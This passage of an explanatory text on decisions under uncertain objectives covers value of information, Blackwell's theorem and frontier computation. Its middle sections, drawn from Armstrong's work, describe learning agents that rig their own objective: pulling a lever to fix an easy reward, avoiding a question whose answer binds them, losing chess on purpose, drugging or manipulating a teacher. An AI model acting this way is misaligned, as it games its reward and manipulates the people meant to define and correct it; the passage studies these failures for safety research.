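| A | C | (8.6, 7.2) | from 0.57 to 0.71 |
| A | B | (9.6, 4.8) | from 0.71 to 0.92 |
| A | A | (10, 0) | from 0.92 to 1 |

These are the corners of the new frontier. Its ends have not moved, because no report can raise the best food score or the best wildlife score above 10. The rest of the frontier has moved outwards, and the new policies dominate B and C. A more accurate report would move the middle corner closer to the ideal point (10, 10), and a perfect report would move it to that point.

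### What the report is worth

The value function V gives the same answer without a list of policies. The trustee starts at even odds and uses Bayes' rule to update to a credence of 0.8 after "food" or 0.2 after "wildlife". The two reports are equally likely. V is 8 at both credences and 7 at even odds, so the report is worth 1 point.

| Accuracy | Credence after each report | Plans | Average V | Gain |
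|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 or 0.4 | B either way | 7 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.7 or 0.3 | B or C | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 0.8 or 0.2 | A or D | 8 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.9 or 0.1 | A or D | 9 | 2 |
| 100% | 1 or 0 | A or D | 10 | 3 |

At 60 per cent accuracy, the report changes the trustee's credence but not their choice, because B is best at any credence from 0.375 to 0.75. The report becomes useful only above 62.5 per cent accuracy, when a report of "wildlife" lowers the credence below 0.375 and the trustee switches to C.

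Weak reports can still be useful together. Suppose two historians work independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time. They agree with probability 0.52, and the credence then moves to 0.69 or 0.31. Plan C is best at 0.31. Together the reports are worth 0.14, but either one alone is worth nothing, so a trustee who judged each historian separately would turn both away.

### Why free evidence does not hurt

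The credences 0.8 and 0.2 average to 0.5, the trustee's starting credence. The average of the possible later credences must always equal the current one, because a trustee who expects to be more confident in food tomorrow should already be more confident today. Since V is convex, its average over the possible later credences is at least its value at their average. On the graph, the straight line from V(0.2) to V(0.8) passes one point above V(0.5). QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* uses the same two facts to show that evidence never raises expected uncertainty, under any concave measure of uncertainty.

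Another argument, which needs no graph, is that the trustee can always ignore the report, so every value pair that was achievable before is still achievable.

The result is usually named after the philosopher and statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. Frank Ramsey had an earlier version in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

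Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, thinks the unrestricted claim is plainly false and looks for the trouble in what the proof presupposes. Three of its conditions are easy to break in the valley:

- The evidence has to be free, and historians charge fees.
- Collecting it must not change what the plans achieve. If the trustee looks for boundary stones on the lower fields and scares off the curlews, B is no longer worth (8, 6).
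- The trustee has to expect to respond to it correctly. Someone who would treat a 60 per cent report as if it were 90 per cent accurate will run A after "food" and D after "wildlife". That is worth only 6, and they would do better to refuse the report and run B for 7.

Good's theorem also assumes a single credence. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents decide. Suppose the trustee's credence that the landowner wanted food is exactly 0.5, and a clerk who has seen her papers offers to reveal whether she and her brother wanted the same thing for the valley. The trustee has no idea what the brother wanted, so their credence that he wanted food is the whole interval from 0 to 1. They also regard his wishes as independent of hers. Either answer would change the trustee's credence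 that she wanted food from 0.5 to that whole interval.

A trustee who uses Γ-maximin will then choose the lottery worth 6.75 on both objectives. Without the clerk's answer, they would have chosen B, worth 7, so they should be willing to give up as much as a quarter of a point to avoid hearing it. This depends on the trustee deciding afresh after the answer. A trustee who could commit to B beforehand would lose nothing, so *Can free evidence be bad?* treats how sequential decisions are handled as the most likely point of dispute.

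### When one test is better than another

An 80 per cent report is at least as good as a 60 per cent one for any decision, because the trustee can turn the first into the second. If they pass on the historian's answer with probability two thirds and reverse it with probability one third, the result is right 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60 per cent of the time. Statisticians call the less accurate report a garbling of the original. The trustee cannot turn a 60 per cent report into an 80 per cent one by altering it.

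Blackwell's theorem says that three ways of ranking two tests always agree. As QuantEcon states it, these conditions are equivalent:

1. In every decision problem, the achievable set with the first test contains the achievable set with the second.
2. The second test is a garbling of the first.
3. The first test leaves expected uncertainty at least as low as the second does, for every concave measure of uncertainty.

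The trustee's shortfall is one of these concave measures because it is a straight line minus the convex V. It is 3 at even odds and 2 at credences of 0.8 and 0.2, so the 80 per cent report lowers it by 1 point, which equals the report's value.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, defined "more informative" by the sets of expected losses a statistician can attain, which are value pairs with the sign reversed. He showed that a test is at least as informative as any garbling of it, but could prove the converse only for two states, which is all the trustee needs. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, covered the general case, extending work by Sherman and Stein on experiments with finitely many outcomes. He noted that for two states, the comparison can be described by a test's two error rates.

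Many pairs of tests can't be ranked. Suppose the estate office has two locked chests. If the landowner meant food, the first chest has a 60 per cent chance of containing a note that says so, and if she meant wildlife, it is empty. The second chest works the same way with food and wildlife swapped. Neither chest is a garbling of the other, because each can prove that she meant one objective, while the other chest can at most make that more likely.

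At even odds, opening the second chest is worth slightly more to the trustee than opening the first. Either chest has a 30 per cent chance of producing a note, which leads to a score of 10. If the first chest is empty, the credence in food falls to 0.29, and plan C has an expected score of 7.29. If the second chest is empty, the credence rises to 0.71, and plan B has an expected score of 7.43. The expected gain is therefore 1.1 from the first chest and 1.2 from the second. If every plan's food and wildlife scores were swapped, the first chest would be the better one.

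### When asking costs too much

A fee is worth paying if it lowers expected utility by less than the evidence raises it. At even odds, the trustee should give up as much as 1 point for the 80 per cent report. The report is worth 0.64 points at p = 0.8 and 0.12 at p = 0.9. Above about 0.92 it is worth nothing, because A would be the best plan even if the answer were "wildlife".

Delay, by contrast, usually reduces the scores themselves. If waiting for the historian means missing a planting season and losing a tenth of every score, the 80 per cent report leaves the trustee with 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is still better than running B at once. With a 70 per cent report, the trustee would get 6.57 and should not wait. The break-even losses are 12.5 per cent for the better report and about 4 per cent for the worse one.

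### A robot that sets its own objective

In all these calculations, the credence changes only as much as the evidence warrants. The designer of a machine that learns its objective must specify a rule for how observations change that credence, and a careless rule lets the machine shift it further than the evidence warrants.

Stuart Armstrong's example in *Reward function learning* is a household robot that can cook or wash. It starts in the middle of a small floor plan, with two uncooked pizzas in the square to the north and a splash of mud in the square to the south. The cooking reward gives 0.5 points per pizza, and the washing reward gives 0.5 points for the mud. Both rewards deduct 0.05 points for each turn the robot stays on. The robot can switch itself off by walking into a wall.

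A lever one square to the west sets the objective to washing, and a lever two squares to the east sets it to cooking. Until the robot reaches a lever, its learning rule gives each objective a probability of one half. The robot values a whole run using the probabilities it holds at the end.

| What the robot does before it stops | Cooking reward | Washing reward | Robot's own valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
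| Cooks | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Cooks and washes | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Cooks, then pulls the cooking lever | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The robot chooses the last policy. The walk to the lever does nothing but lower both rewards by 0.15, so cooking and stopping dominates this policy. Cooking and washing also dominates it. But once the robot has pulled the lever, its rule counts only the cooking reward.

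The lever attracts the robot because V is convex, which makes evidence valuable but also rewards certainty that the robot has manufactured. For this robot, V is 0.95 when cooking is certainly right, 0.45 when washing is certainly right, and 0.6 at even odds. An honest answer that took no time would make the robot certain of cooking half the time and of washing the other half, for an average of 0.7. The lever makes it certain of cooking every time, which more than makes up for the three extra turns.

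Armstrong finds that one possible fix, valuing each reward at the probabilities the robot holds when it earns that reward, makes the robot's behavior stranger. The robot pulls the cooking lever, cooks, walks back to pull the washing lever, and washes. It credits itself with 1.05 points, but because of all this walking it earns only 0.55 if cooking is the right objective and 0.05 if washing is.

The lever robot also causes a problem for Q-learning, a common training method that estimates the value of each action from the reward that follows it and the value of the next state. When the robot cooks, its rule still gives cooking a probability of one half, so Q-learning records only half of the reward that the robot will later claim. A method that waits until the end of each run can learn the lever policy, but in doing so it learns to take actions whose only purpose is to justify earlier ones.

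### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong's first requirement is that a learning process be unriggable. *Reward function learning* defines this as meaning that the probabilities depend on what has happened and not on the agent's plans, and that the present probabilities always equal the average of the later ones, whatever the agent does next. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) puts the requirement in terms of rewards, saying that the agent's policy must not affect the expected reward function. An agent with an unriggable process can't push its learning towards an objective that is easier to satisfy.

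The robot's learning becomes unriggable if we replace the cooking lever with the robot's owner, remove the other lever, and assume the owner's wishes are fixed beforehand. Before the robot asks, both answers are equally likely, and nothing it does will change those odds. Armstrong says the best policy is to ask first. But if the distances and penalties are the same as before, asking is worth only 0.5, the average of 0.75 and 0.25, while cooking and washing without asking is worth 0.6. Learning the answer would add 0.1 if the robot could do it without walking, but the walk there and back subtracts 0.2.

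The trustee can still exploit a learning process that is unriggable. They have no reason to prefer one answer to the other, since the best score is 10 either way, but they do have a reason to want an answer. If the court let a coin toss settle what the will meant, the trustee would toss the coin, run A or D accordingly, and record a score of 10. The toss favours neither answer, so it passes the test for unriggability. But it gives no evidence of what the landowner meant, so B would still have been the better choice.

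*Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm its reward function or pick one at random, with the same odds for each function either way. If the agent counts both as learning, it will pick at random when the human is slow.

The stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable. Here each possible environment, meaning each complete account of how the world would respond to the agent, comes with its own probabilities for the reward functions. The agent can only find out which environment it is in:

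P(R | history) = the sum, over all environments, of P(R | environment) × P(environment | history).

The trustee's original problem has this form. What the landowner meant was settled before she died, and the historian can only uncover it.

### Asking a parent

Armstrong and colleagues compare the kinds of learning using the example of a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and takes the answer as final. Reward is easier to earn in banking, which gives 10 points, than in medicine, which gives 1. Whether asking one parent is a good way to learn depends on what the child believes about the parents.

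- If they are sure to agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals a fact about the family.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

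Independent parents make the process influenceable because they can disagree. In one possible family, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right. For that certainty to reflect facts about the environment, banking must be right in every family where the mother would say "banker", including this one. By the same reasoning, a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine, so medicine must also be right in this family, and no assignment of rewards to families satisfies both requirements.

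In the riggable case, the child will even give up reward to get the preferred answer. If asking the mother lowers both rewards by 1 point, the child still asks her, because the child counts that as 10 − 1 = 9 points, more than the 1 point that comes with the father's answer.

Their chess example shows how badly an unriggable process can fail. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the two reward functions, so that it gets a reward if the other side wins. The chance that it ends up with the reward for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

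Some riggable rules look reasonable. Suppose an AI meets two guards, one of whom always lies, and is instructed to adopt the truthful guard's answer as its objective once it is 99 per cent sure which guard that is. If it is already 98 per cent sure, and expects that guard to name an objective that is hard to achieve, it does better by its own standards if it stops investigating. It then expects free evidence to be harmful, which can't happen to an agent whose credence follows the evidence.

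### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, since the average of the agent's later beliefs about a fixed fact equals its present belief. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, usually on a larger set of environments, which predicts the same observations and gives the same expected reward function after every complete history. Each policy has the same value under both processes, so the same policies are best under both.

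The equivalence is less reassuring than it sounds. For the child with independent parents, the matching process works like this:

| Mother's and father's answers | Reward function in that family |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |
| One of each | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to say either career, and the average of the first and last rows is the plain banker reward. The same arithmetic works for the other answers. The child therefore acts as if learning a real fact, but in some families that fact is a reward function nobody proposed, which subtracts points for success in one of the careers. The theorem also applies to the chess player, who would still lose on purpose.

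Unriggability prevents the lever robot's mistake. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some other policy is sure to do better under every reward function the agent might learn. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this, but that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy do it. An agent with a riggable process may behave sensibly with its present rewards, but only because those rewards happen not to make such a sacrifice optimal.

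### What the answer would have been

A riggable process can be made uninfluenceable by asking what the agent would have learnt if it had acted differently. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what somebody wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't influence its objective. If it refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. To prevent this, the instruction can refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

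The general construction fixes a default policy. For each environment, it assigns each reward function the probability that the original process would have produced it under that policy. The agent then learns about its environment in the ordinary way and can follow any policy.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. The agent starts next to a pile of money to the north, worth 10 under the banker reward, and a stethoscope to the south, worth 1 under the doctor reward. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each turn reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. A standard agent splits its credence evenly between the two rewards until it asks a parent, then takes the first answer as final. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so the right reward is whichever one she would name.

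They ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each setup. Q-learning works here, unlike with the levers, because an episode ends as soon as the agent takes the money or the stethoscope, so no later answer can change what that was worth. The scores below are the true scores if the mother is right.

| What the agent knows at the start | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money: 9.9 |
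| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys: 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys: 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys: 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys: 5.2 |

The first two rows are the most convincing because they hold whichever parent is the proper authority. In the first, the standard agent asks a question it already knows the answer to, and the detour lowers its return by 0.4 under both rewards. In the second, it refuses to ask because the answer would commit it to medicine. With its credence at one half, the money appears to be worth 4.9, and the agent never does anything that would correct this.

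In the third row, the standard agent goes to the father because he is nearer, and it expects a score of 5.2. Its true score is 2.45 only because the experimenters decided that the mother's answer counts. If the father's answer counted instead, the standard agent would have been right to go to him, and the counterfactual agent would have learned from the wrong person, even though its method of learning was sound.

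### The right fact to learn

Armstrong notes in *Reward function learning* that an uninfluenceable process need not learn the right objective. A process that never learns anything is uninfluenceable, and so is one that finds out what the owner wants and does the opposite. In another version of the household example, an infant who answers at random is in the box to the west, and "do what the infant says" is as uninfluenceable as "do what the adult says". The property guarantees that whatever the agent learns about is outside its control, but the designer still has to choose what that is.

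Even a well-chosen fact may not be enough. One reader of the *Pitfalls* paper liked the aim of defining such properties mathematically but thought this approach was probably a dead end. Suppose the reward function counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles, and nothing the agent does can change the probability that this is the right reward function. The learning is then uninfluenceable, but the agent still has an incentive to drug the teacher. The definition prevents the agent from influencing which objective it learns, but does not prevent it from manipulating the teacher's mind to achieve that objective. The reader suggested modelling the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment, as Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter do in their work on agents that tamper with feedback.

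The same reader worried that if people's answers can be influenced, an agent built to assume they can't may have odd beliefs about the world, with unsafe or merely wasteful results. The reader had looked for a simple example but had not found a clear one. They would also have first asked how to design the environment so that the feedback is hard to tamper with, and turned to the agent's beliefs only where that failed.

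Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Most proposals for learning from human feedback allow this. Armstrong would still accept a little rigging in exchange for other advantages, if someone could measure and limit it.

A more hopeful commenter on *Reward function learning* proposed a separate module that learns human values from labelled examples and never predicts how its own questions will change the answers. The module would ask the questions with the highest value of information. Armstrong replied that such questions could be extremely manipulative if a particular series of them would lead the person to endorse something they would now find horrifying. The commenter answered that a question has little value when the module can already predict the reply. Armstrong saw this as the whole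 problem, because a designer may have programmed the agent to treat the reply as permission, which is valuable to the agent even when predictable.

This dispute affects cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot tries to serve a person whose reward function it doesn't know. Its supporters can say that the robot merely learns a fact about the person. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* describes a robot that has to find out whether to deliver something to a home or an office, which takes more energy to reach. If the right destination is by definition the one the person names when asked, the robot will try to force the person to name the home.

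Armstrong's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about which objective is right. He writes that when a machine asks someone what they want, the machine learns about their preferences, but the person also learns about them and forms new ones, and these effects can't be cleanly separated. He is more optimistic about the counterfactual remedy, but it needs a default policy that learns without also pursuing its own goals, and he regards defining one as the remaining challenge.

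Commenters on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* disagreed about how much of people's values already exists for a machine to learn at the start. One distinguished narrow values, such as having a nice time now and staying in control of one's machines, from ambitious values about how the universe should be in the long run. This commenter argued that people already have most of the narrow values but would arrive at coherent ambitious ones only after long reflection, so a machine can't infer the ambitious ones from present behaviour. Another thought that people's values must already be implicit in how their brains work, since otherwise people would have no reason to care where the reflection led. The first replied that caring about the reflection is itself a narrow value.

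## Computing and measuring the frontier

Once the historian offered a report, the trustee's five plans became 25 policies, one for each way of assigning plans to the possible reports. With ten possible reports, there would be nearly ten million. The trustee can still find the best policy at a given credence without listing them all, because the weighted sum has a separate term for each report. The trustee can therefore pick the best plan for each report separately, which takes only ten choices among five plans. Many methods for computing a frontier repeat this calculation at well-chosen credences.

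### A search in seven steps

Suppose the trustee has never seen the table of plans, but can name a credence and get back the best plan for it, with that plan's two scores. The trustee first asks about each objective alone, getting A at credence 1 and D at credence 0. These two plans tie at p = 0.5, where each is worth 5. If any plan lies beyond the straight line from A to D, the one farthest beyond it has the highest expected utility at that credence. The trustee asks for the best plan at 0.5 and gets B, worth 7. The trustee then repeats the procedure on the segments from A to B and from B to D.

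| Step | Credence | Known plans that tie there | Value of the tie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | A, worth 10 |
| 2 | 0 | | | D, worth 10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | A and D | 5 | B, worth 7 |
| 4 | 0.75 | A and B | 7.5 | Nothing better |
| 5 | 1/3 | B and D | 6.67 | C, worth 7 |
| 6 | 0.375 | B and C | 6.75 | Nothing better |
| 7 | 0.25 | C and D | 7.5 | Nothing better |

When no policy scores higher than the two tied policies, none lies beyond the segment joining them, so that segment is an edge of the frontier. After seven optimisations, the trustee has found all four corners and proved that there are no others.

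In general, each corner takes one optimisation to find and each edge takes one to confirm, so a frontier with N corners takes 2N − 1 optimisations. *How good is the Chord algorithm?* (Daskalakis, Diakonikolas and Yannakakis, 2013) credits this count to Eisner and Severance and adds that people have often reinvented the method. Archimedes used it to find the area under a parabola, and programmers use it to simplify curves in computer graphics.

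At the two ends of the frontier, ties can lead the search to return a dominated plan. If the court had approved the plan with nest boxes, worth (10, 2), a search that maximised only food might return A instead, because the two tie on food. The search would find the nest-box plan later, at p = 0.75, but would waste one optimisation and leave A on the list. Breaking ties on one objective by the other prevents this. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, proves that this method always gives a corner of the convex hull, for any number of objectives.

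Bachtler also proves that it is enough to solve the problem at the credences where the best policy changes, provided the solver returns all tied policies. The trustee could then find all four plans with three optimisations, at credences 0.25, 0.375 and 0.75. But most of the work is finding these credences, which the trustee doesn't know in advance.

### Stopping early

A frontier may have too many corners to find them all, but the search can stop early and still limit the possible loss. V is convex, so it never rises above the straight line between two known values. After step 3, that line limits V to 8 at p = 1/3, where B and D are both worth 6.67. The gap is smaller at credences above 0.5, so a trustee who stops at step 3 can lose at most 1.33 points at any credence. The missing plan is C, and omitting it actually loses at most 0.33 points.

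On a smooth curve the search never finishes, but doubling the number of line segments cuts the largest gap between the segments and the curve to about a quarter. For the quarter disc of radius 10, that gap is 2.93 after two optimisations, 0.76 after three, 0.19 after five and 0.05 after nine.

Daskalakis and colleagues compare the number of optimisations with the fewest points that could achieve the same accuracy. They require that for every policy, some lottery over the policies found comes within a factor of 1 + ε of it on both objectives. If scores range from 2^(−m) to 2^m, the ratio grows in the worst case in proportion to

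(m + log(1/ε)) / (log m + log log(1/ε)).

For random problems whose points are spread roughly uniformly, the average ratio grows only as log m + log log(1/ε). No algorithm can keep the ratio below a fixed constant on every problem, because the only information available about the curve comes from the optimisations the algorithm runs.

Daskalakis and colleagues distinguish the number of optimisations from the number of options someone must consider at the end. A doctor choosing a radiotherapy plan can examine only a few candidates closely, and the doctor's time costs more than the computer's. The set of policies the search finds can be reduced to at most twice the minimum number needed for the required accuracy.

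The solver may be inexact. If it is guaranteed only to come within a factor of 1.05 of the best weighted sum, then at p = 1/3 it could return B, worth 6.67, instead of C, worth 7, and the trustee would wrongly conclude that the edge from B to D was complete. The error is limited, because a lottery with a 5/14 chance of B and a 9/14 chance of D is worth (2.86, 8.57), which is within the same factor of C on both objectives. *Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) gives a search with a general guarantee of this kind. If the solver comes within a factor of α, the search comes within a factor of (1 + ε)·α, for any ε between 0 and 1.

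### Finding plan E

The search won't return E however long it runs. Missing E matters only if the trustee can't draw lots and must follow a rule other than a weighted sum, such as the earlier minimums of 5 for food and 7 for wildlife.

The trustee needs a different method to find plans like E. One is to maximise food subject to a minimum wildlife score, then repeat with the minimum set just above the wildlife score of the plan found. This gives A, B, E, C and D in order, and a sixth optimisation finds no plan. Another is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which multiplies each plan's shortfall from the ideal point on each objective by a weight, and picks the plan whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. With weights of 3 for food and 5 for wildlife, E scores 15, B scores 20 and C scores 21, so the method selects E. Tchebycheff scalarisation is minimax regret with the units changed, and with suitable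 weights it can select any undominated plan.

Listing every undominated policy may produce many that are nearly the same. Roijers and colleagues describe keeping a smaller set, chosen so that for every policy left out, some kept policy is no more than a fixed amount, the slack, worse on any objective. With a slack of 1 point, the trustee needs only A, B and C, because C is within a point of D on wildlife and B is within a point of E.

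Someone who can't state a weight may still want the list. Roijers and colleagues point out that choosing weights means judging hypothetical tradeoffs, which can be much harder than choosing among real alternatives.

### Policies that act over time

In a Markov decision process, a policy is stationary if its choice depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. Even a process with 20 states and two actions in each has about a million stationary deterministic policies.

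If the two objectives are rewards in the same known environment, a credence p in the first reduces the problem to one with a single reward. At every step, that reward is p times the first reward plus (1 − p) times the second, so its expected total is the same weighted sum of the two expected totals. Standard methods then apply, and some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal.

Roijers and colleagues call a set of policies a convex coverage set if it contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights. The trustee's four supported plans form such a set without the lotteries that tie with them. Roijers and colleagues thought it was not obvious that finitely many runs of a single-objective method could cover infinitely many weights, and wrote in their survey that a guarantee would be a nontrivial result. With two objectives, the segment-by-segment search guarantees this coverage,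 because there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies and therefore finitely many corners.

White and Kim proposed solving the problem as a POMDP, but this is less efficient. POMDPs with no final step are undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm solves them all. When there are two rewards and the environment is known, the problem is much easier, and specialised methods can compute its coverage set exactly.

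The kind of policy an agent needs depends on how it combines the objectives and whether it may randomise. Roijers and colleagues distinguish these cases for problems with no final step:

| How the objectives combine | Without randomising | With randomising |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights known | One deterministic stationary policy | The same |
| Weighted sum, weights unknown | A convex coverage set of such policies | The same |
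| Another increasing rule, known | One deterministic policy, possibly non-stationary | One lottery over deterministic stationary policies |
| Another increasing rule, unknown | All undominated value pairs, including those of non-stationary policies | A convex coverage set, whose policies the agent can mix |

An agent needs the whole undominated set only if it isn't allowed to randomise and doesn't yet know which nonlinear rule it will use. This surprised Roijers and colleagues, because most of the literature treats that set as the standard solution.

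The earlier example of alternating between two lopsided actions shows why a deterministic policy may need to be non-stationary. Alternating dominates the balanced action only if each reward counts for more than half as much as the one before it. With heavier discounting, the objective served second gets less than it would from the balanced action.

Under a nonlinear rule, the best action can also depend on past rewards. Suppose an agent's final score is the lower of its two totals, and its last action adds either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it has earned (3, 3) so far, it should take the first, for a score of 7 instead of 3. If it has earned (5, 0), it should take the second, for a score of 5 instead of 4. An agent that maximises a weighted sum can ignore what it has earned, because past rewards add the same amount to every option.

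Roijers and colleagues report a result by Feinberg and Shwartz for an agent that maximises one objective subject to minimums on M others. If the minimums are achievable, the agent needs at most M random actions, all within some finite number of steps, and can then follow a deterministic stationary policy.

### When the hypotheses disagree about the world

So far the two objectives have shared one environment, but an agent may have two hypotheses that differ both in what is valuable and in how the world responds to its actions. Grand-Clément gives a small example with two actions. In the first environment, action 1 reaches a goal worth 1 point in total and action 2 does nothing. In the second, action 2 reaches a goal worth 4 points and action 1 does nothing. Each step of delay halves the value of the goal.

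| Policy | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Action 1, then action 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Action 2, then action 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0.67 | 2.67 |

The frontier runs from (0.5, 4) to (1, 2), and no stationary policy reaches it. An agent that has tried action 2 and is still at the start knows it is in the first environment, so it should switch to action 1. A stationary policy can't use this evidence because the state hasn't changed. At even odds, the best stationary policy always takes action 2 and has an expected utility of 2, while trying action 2 and then switching to action 1 has an expected utility of 2.25.

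Averaging the two environments, as one averages two rewards, can give the wrong value for a policy. In the averaged environment, each action works half the time, independently at every step, so repeating action 2 appears to be worth 2.67. But if action 2 fails once, it will always fail, so the policy is worth only 2.

Grand-Clément proves that the achievable set is still convex, closed and bounded if policies can depend on the whole history. The segment-by-segment search therefore still works, but each step may become very hard because finding the best policy for a weighted sum is NP-hard, even with two environments and equal weights.

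Discounting limits how far ahead the agent has to plan, but the planning problem may still be too large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, everything after the first 44 steps is worth less than 0.1 in total. An agent could therefore plan those steps carefully and then stop adapting. But with two actions and two possible next states at each step, there are more than 10^26 histories of that length.

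### What training reached and what is possible

If a learning algorithm replaces an exact solver, the resulting frontier shows the policies the algorithm found, which may be much worse than the best ones. Suppose the trustee's search uses an algorithm that never learns plan B. At p = 0.5, C and E tie for the best of the remaining plans, at 6. The resulting frontier has corners at A, E, C and D, so E looks like a good compromise, and the shortfall at even odds appears to be 4 points instead of 3.

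Poor training at the ends of the frontier has the opposite effect, making the shortfall look smaller than it is. If the algorithm finds B but reaches only 9 for food alone and 9 for wildlife alone, the shortfall appears to be 2. Unless each optimisation is checked separately, the measured gap between a compromise and two specialists may therefore be larger or smaller than the true loss from not knowing the objective.

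Training a new policy for every weight takes a lot of computation, so Kusari and How predicted the best values at weights they had not solved. Besides the per-step reward in their maze, they varied the penalty for ending in a bad state from −1 to −5. The mean squared error was below 0.00001 at four of five test values, including −6, which is outside that range. But Kusari and How note that changing this penalty didn't affect the values of the other states, so the test provides little evidence about predicting values when the best policy changes. A designer who records each solved policy's two scores separately can compute a lower bound on V at every credence without predicting anything.

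### Frontiers from noisy scores

The scores may also be estimates. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies a policymaker who selects individuals, such as videos to promote. Each has a profit score and a welfare score, either of which can be negative. For a given weight on welfare, the best policy selects every individual whose weighted score is at least zero. If the policymaker has only estimates, the frontier of achievable policies can't extend beyond the frontier for exact scores.

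The expected loss per individual is at most the weighted average of the mean errors in the two scores, because the loss from a wrong decision never exceeds the error in the estimated weighted score. For example, if someone's true weighted score is 0.2 and the policy rejects them, the loss is 0.2. The policy rejects them only if their estimated score is below zero, which means the estimate is off by more than 0.2.

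In simulations, Rolf and colleagues added random noise to the true scores. More noise moved the frontiers inwards and made them vary more between trials. They incorrectly state that the noisy scores in their first simulation are calibrated, meaning that individuals with an estimate of 2 have an average true score of 2. If true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, an estimate of 2 corresponds to an average true score of only 0.4, because extreme estimates are mostly noise.

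This error distorts the tradeoff. Suppose profit and welfare are independent and count equally, with noise of 0.5 in the profit scores and 2 in the welfare scores, as in another of their simulations. The table gives the average value per individual considered.

| Method | Average value |
|---|---|
| Select on exact scores | 0.28 |
| Select on noisy scores, shrunk to correct for noise | 0.20 |
| Select on noisy scores as they stand | 0.16 |
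| What the uncorrected scores predict for that policy | 0.50 |

A policymaker who doesn't correct the scores gives the noisier objective too much influence, so the policy's true performance lies inside the frontier. Evaluating the policy with the same scores makes it appear to lie outside the frontier, with better performance than perfect information would allow.

Correlation between the objectives can help, because an accurate profit score then also helps predict welfare. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same noise levels, the profit estimate predicts welfare as well as the welfare estimate does. In that simulation, increasing the weight on welfare beyond a certain point reduced welfare, because the policy made too little use of the evidence in the profit score.

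Rolf and colleagues found a similar effect with data on abalone, a type of shellfish. Profit depended on meat and shell size, and welfare depended on age, since harvesting older animals is more sustainable. With 33 training examples, 1 per cent of the original set, the estimated scores still produced a useful range of tradeoffs. With 16 examples, the age estimates were so poor that giving welfare any weight reduced welfare.

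Their largest test used 39,817 YouTube videos, with profit based on view counts and quality based on a model's estimate of the probability that a video promoted a debunked conspiracy theory. The estimated frontier bowed outward. At the policy with the most engagement, giving up 0.1 per cent of engagement raised average quality by 1.1 per cent. Near the other end, with a weight of 0.8 on quality, a further 0.3 per cent gain in quality required giving up 5.2 per cent of engagement.

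This curve was checked on 541 hand-labelled videos. The policies performed better on these videos than the estimated frontier had predicted, though still worse than policies that used the labels themselves. The check was probably too favourable, because the quality model had been trained on the same videos.
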